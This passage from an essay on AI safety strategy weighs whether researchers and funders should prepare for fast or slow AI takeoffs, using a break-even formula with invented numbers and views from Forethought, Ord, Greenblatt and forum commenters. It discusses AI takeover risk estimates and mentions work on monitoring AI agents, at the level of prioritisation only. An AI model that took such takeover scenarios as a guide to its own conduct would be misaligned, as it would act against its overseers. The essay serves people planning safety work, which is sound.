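Forethought thinks work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years. People who already know the field and can start immediately should aim at the early end. They could plausibly reduce risk enough in the 2027 case to make up for the future being less valuable in that case.

Funders should aim their spending at scenarios nearer 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, safety work will probably be short of skilled people rather than money, and it is hard to see how anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in that time. A slower takeoff might include a long period when funders could pay for AIs that do research and that people can still control. Funders could run thousands of copies of one such AI without recruiting each one, so this could absorb far more money than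 hiring people.

Money and skilled labour therefore have different affectability in the break-even formula. If a foundation has $10 billion but can usefully spend only $2 billion of it before a fast takeoff ends, its affectability there falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. With the other invented numbers unchanged, its break-even ratio rises from 7.8 to 39. So a researcher and the foundation that pays her could agree about every probability and still be right to prepare for different takeoffs.

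For work that improves the future only if AI doesn't take over, Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario, because it thinks takeover is less likely if AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 70% in a slow takeoff and 50% in a fast one, that difference alone makes coup-prevention work aimed at the slow takeoff 1.4 times as valuable as work aimed at the fast one.

Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that late AI is safer. Today's models learn first from human writing, so they acquire a deep understanding of human values that later training can build on. A future method might instead train AI from scratch to win strategy games, which could make it much harder to teach human goals. If AI arrives by 2027, it will probably come from today's methods. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

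### Influence that may not last

People concerned with AI safety have unusual access to today's leading AI companies. Many of them work at or with these companies, so a company may adopt their methods or take their unusual concerns seriously. Forethought expects this influence to decline as more people enter the field, and especially if a government takes over the leading project or the lead passes to China. A forum discussion titled *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* makes the same point and adds that a less sympathetic company could build the decisive system.

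Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who take an early intelligence explosion seriously have an outsized effect, because few currently do.

In the formula, losing influence lowers the affectability of a slow takeoff. If the engineer expected to lose half of her influence before her work mattered, *a* for the slow takeoff would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the break-even ratio would fall from 7.8 to 3.9. The fast takeoff would then deserve more weight even at Cotton-Barratt's tenfold ratio of default work.

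She has to avoid counting newcomers to the field twice. If a thousand people join, their research belongs in *W*, and only their effect on her chance of being heard belongs in *a*. They might improve that chance. A minister who ignored one engineer in 2026 might listen to her in 2032 because a thousand others agree with her.

The engineer's influence could also decline after AI arrives. In a five-year takeoff that begins in 2028, a government could take over the leading company in the second year, and the research director who trusted her might lose the power to act on her advice. So the engineer can't assume that an early arrival preserves her influence.

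### What a change in speed is worth

So far, the comparison has treated the probability of each takeoff as fixed. For people who can change the speed, a different formula applies:

gain in overall chance of success = reduction in the probability of a fast takeoff × (chance of success in a slow takeoff − chance in a fast one)

Suppose success is 70% likely in a slow takeoff and 50% likely in a fast one, and a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance of success is then 64%. Making a fast takeoff one percentage point less likely, and a slow one correspondingly more likely, raises that by 0.2 points to 64.2%.

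As in the earlier policy example, matching this gain with research on fast takeoffs would take hundreds of extra researcher-years, in this case about 290. Ten people who spent two years trying to slow takeoff would do more good than by researching fast takeoffs if they had better than about a 1-in-130 chance of making a fast takeoff ten percentage points less likely. But they might also make it *more* likely, and they would need to subtract the chance of that.

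The gain is proportional to the gap between 70% and 50%, which is invented. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a much wider gap. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in his most favourable scenario, which has strong political support for safety and a slow, controlled takeoff, and at 75% in his least favourable one, where hardly anyone makes an effort on safety. If speed explained the whole difference, each percentage point of probability moved from a fast takeoff to a slow one would lower the risk by 0.68 points. But the scenarios also differ in how much governments and companies do about safety, so speed can account for only part of the gap, and a law that slowed AI without increasing safety work would lower the risk by less.

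In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord describes two ways a speed-up could lower the chance of success. First, it could remove warning shots. People learned to regulate cars and guns after weaker versions had caused manageable harm. If AI made five years of progress in one, it might skip the failures that would have taught people what to fix. Second, it could widen the gap between companies. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If the leader begins to improve five times as fast, a one-year lead becomes equivalent to five years of progress at the old pace, and its rivals have more reason to race.

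The value of the future had little effect on the break-even ratio, but it matters much more when the aim is to change the speed of takeoff. If the future after a slow takeoff is worth 1.4 times as much, the difference between slow and fast is 0.7 × 1.4 − 0.5, or 0.48, instead of 0.2. Slowing takeoff is then 2.4 times as valuable. Someone trying to change the speed should therefore spend more time on Forethought's questions about the future than someone choosing a research project should.

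A policy that slows AI can do more harm than good. Ord would like a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until society decides to lift it. But he accepts that it could cause a backlash, let unused computing power build up, or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race once it ends. Suppose a policy makes a fast takeoff five points less likely but also lowers the chance of success in a slow takeoff from 70% to 68%. The overall chance of success then falls from 64% to 63.5%, because the two-point loss applies to every slow takeoff, and those make up three-quarters of all cases under the policy.

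### A portfolio of work for different scenarios

The engineer may never be confident enough in these numbers to rely on one scenario. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates instead of betting on one. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

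Even people known for early forecasts give wide ranges. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at almost every intellectual task is 2030, but he also sees a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would leave out almost two-thirds of the probability.

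In the interview, Ord compares the problem to one facing a town near a volcano that could erupt next year or in ten years. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. The mayor shouldn't pick the most convenient date just because the experts are uncertain.

Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early AI, while AI safety specialists may prepare too little for late AI. He once doubted that he had time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He says other five-year projects might lose as much as half. Even with that loss, a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the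 alternative would still do five times as much.

He also admits that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be better than quicker options about half the time once AI timelines were taken into account.

A late arrival also changes which preparations are worthwhile. By 2035, different companies could be leading AI, China might have a strong chip industry, and high unemployment could have made voters much keener to regulate. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that depend on today's politicians and companies. He also warns that safety advocates could lose credibility if people remember them for dramatic forecasts that didn't come true.

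Ord recommends that people specialise within this portfolio rather than each divide their time across it. In his view, the mistake would be for everyone to make the same bet. A researcher who can achieve something now should do so, and an official with a rare chance to reach a senior post in ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. If it does arrive first, she may feel foolish, but that wouldn't mean she made the wrong decision.

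A commenter on Ord's essay replied that most people should still focus on early AI, because it is riskier and because it is easier to design work for a world that has changed less. The commenter gave AI research a 25% chance of being fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They also expected work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI came late, and thought this was less true of work aimed at late AI if AI came early.

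This last claim can change the answer in the break-even formula. If half the value of work on fast takeoffs carries over to slow ones, but only a tenth carries over in the other direction, the break-even ratio falls from 7.8 to 4.3. If the slow takeoff attracts five times as much work, the engineer should now work on the fast one, whereas before she would have chosen the slow one.

A commenter on a copy of *Broad Timelines* posted to another forum doubted that work aimed at early AI does so little harm if AI comes late. They thought Anthropic and others had used the possibility of early AI to justify joining the race, and had then pushed the race forward. This objection applies to building more capable AI for the sake of safety, but much less to testing monitoring software.

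Another commenter disagreed with Ord about how well prepared specialists already are for early AI. The commenter had seen almost no research on how people would solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon, and thought the best answer was to pause AI. A group's portfolio can look balanced because half its projects are about near-term AI, even if none of them would finish in time.

Spreading effort across projects can also waste it when each project needs a minimum number of people. Suppose a method for monitoring AI agents and a plan for training officials each need six people for a year. A group of ten that puts five people on each finishes neither. It would do better to put all ten on one and leave the other to a different group, even if it thinks both are equally important.

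The break-even formula leads to similar advice for small groups even without a minimum size. Suppose people will do 1,000 researcher-years on a fast takeoff by default and 10,000 on a slow one. With a break-even ratio of 7.8, the first 286 extra researcher-years should all go to the fast takeoff. After that, about 89% of further work should go to the slow one, to keep the two totals at that ratio. A group of ten planning its next year should therefore put everyone on the fast takeoff, while a funder that can pay for thousands of researcher-years should support both and put most of the money into the slow one.
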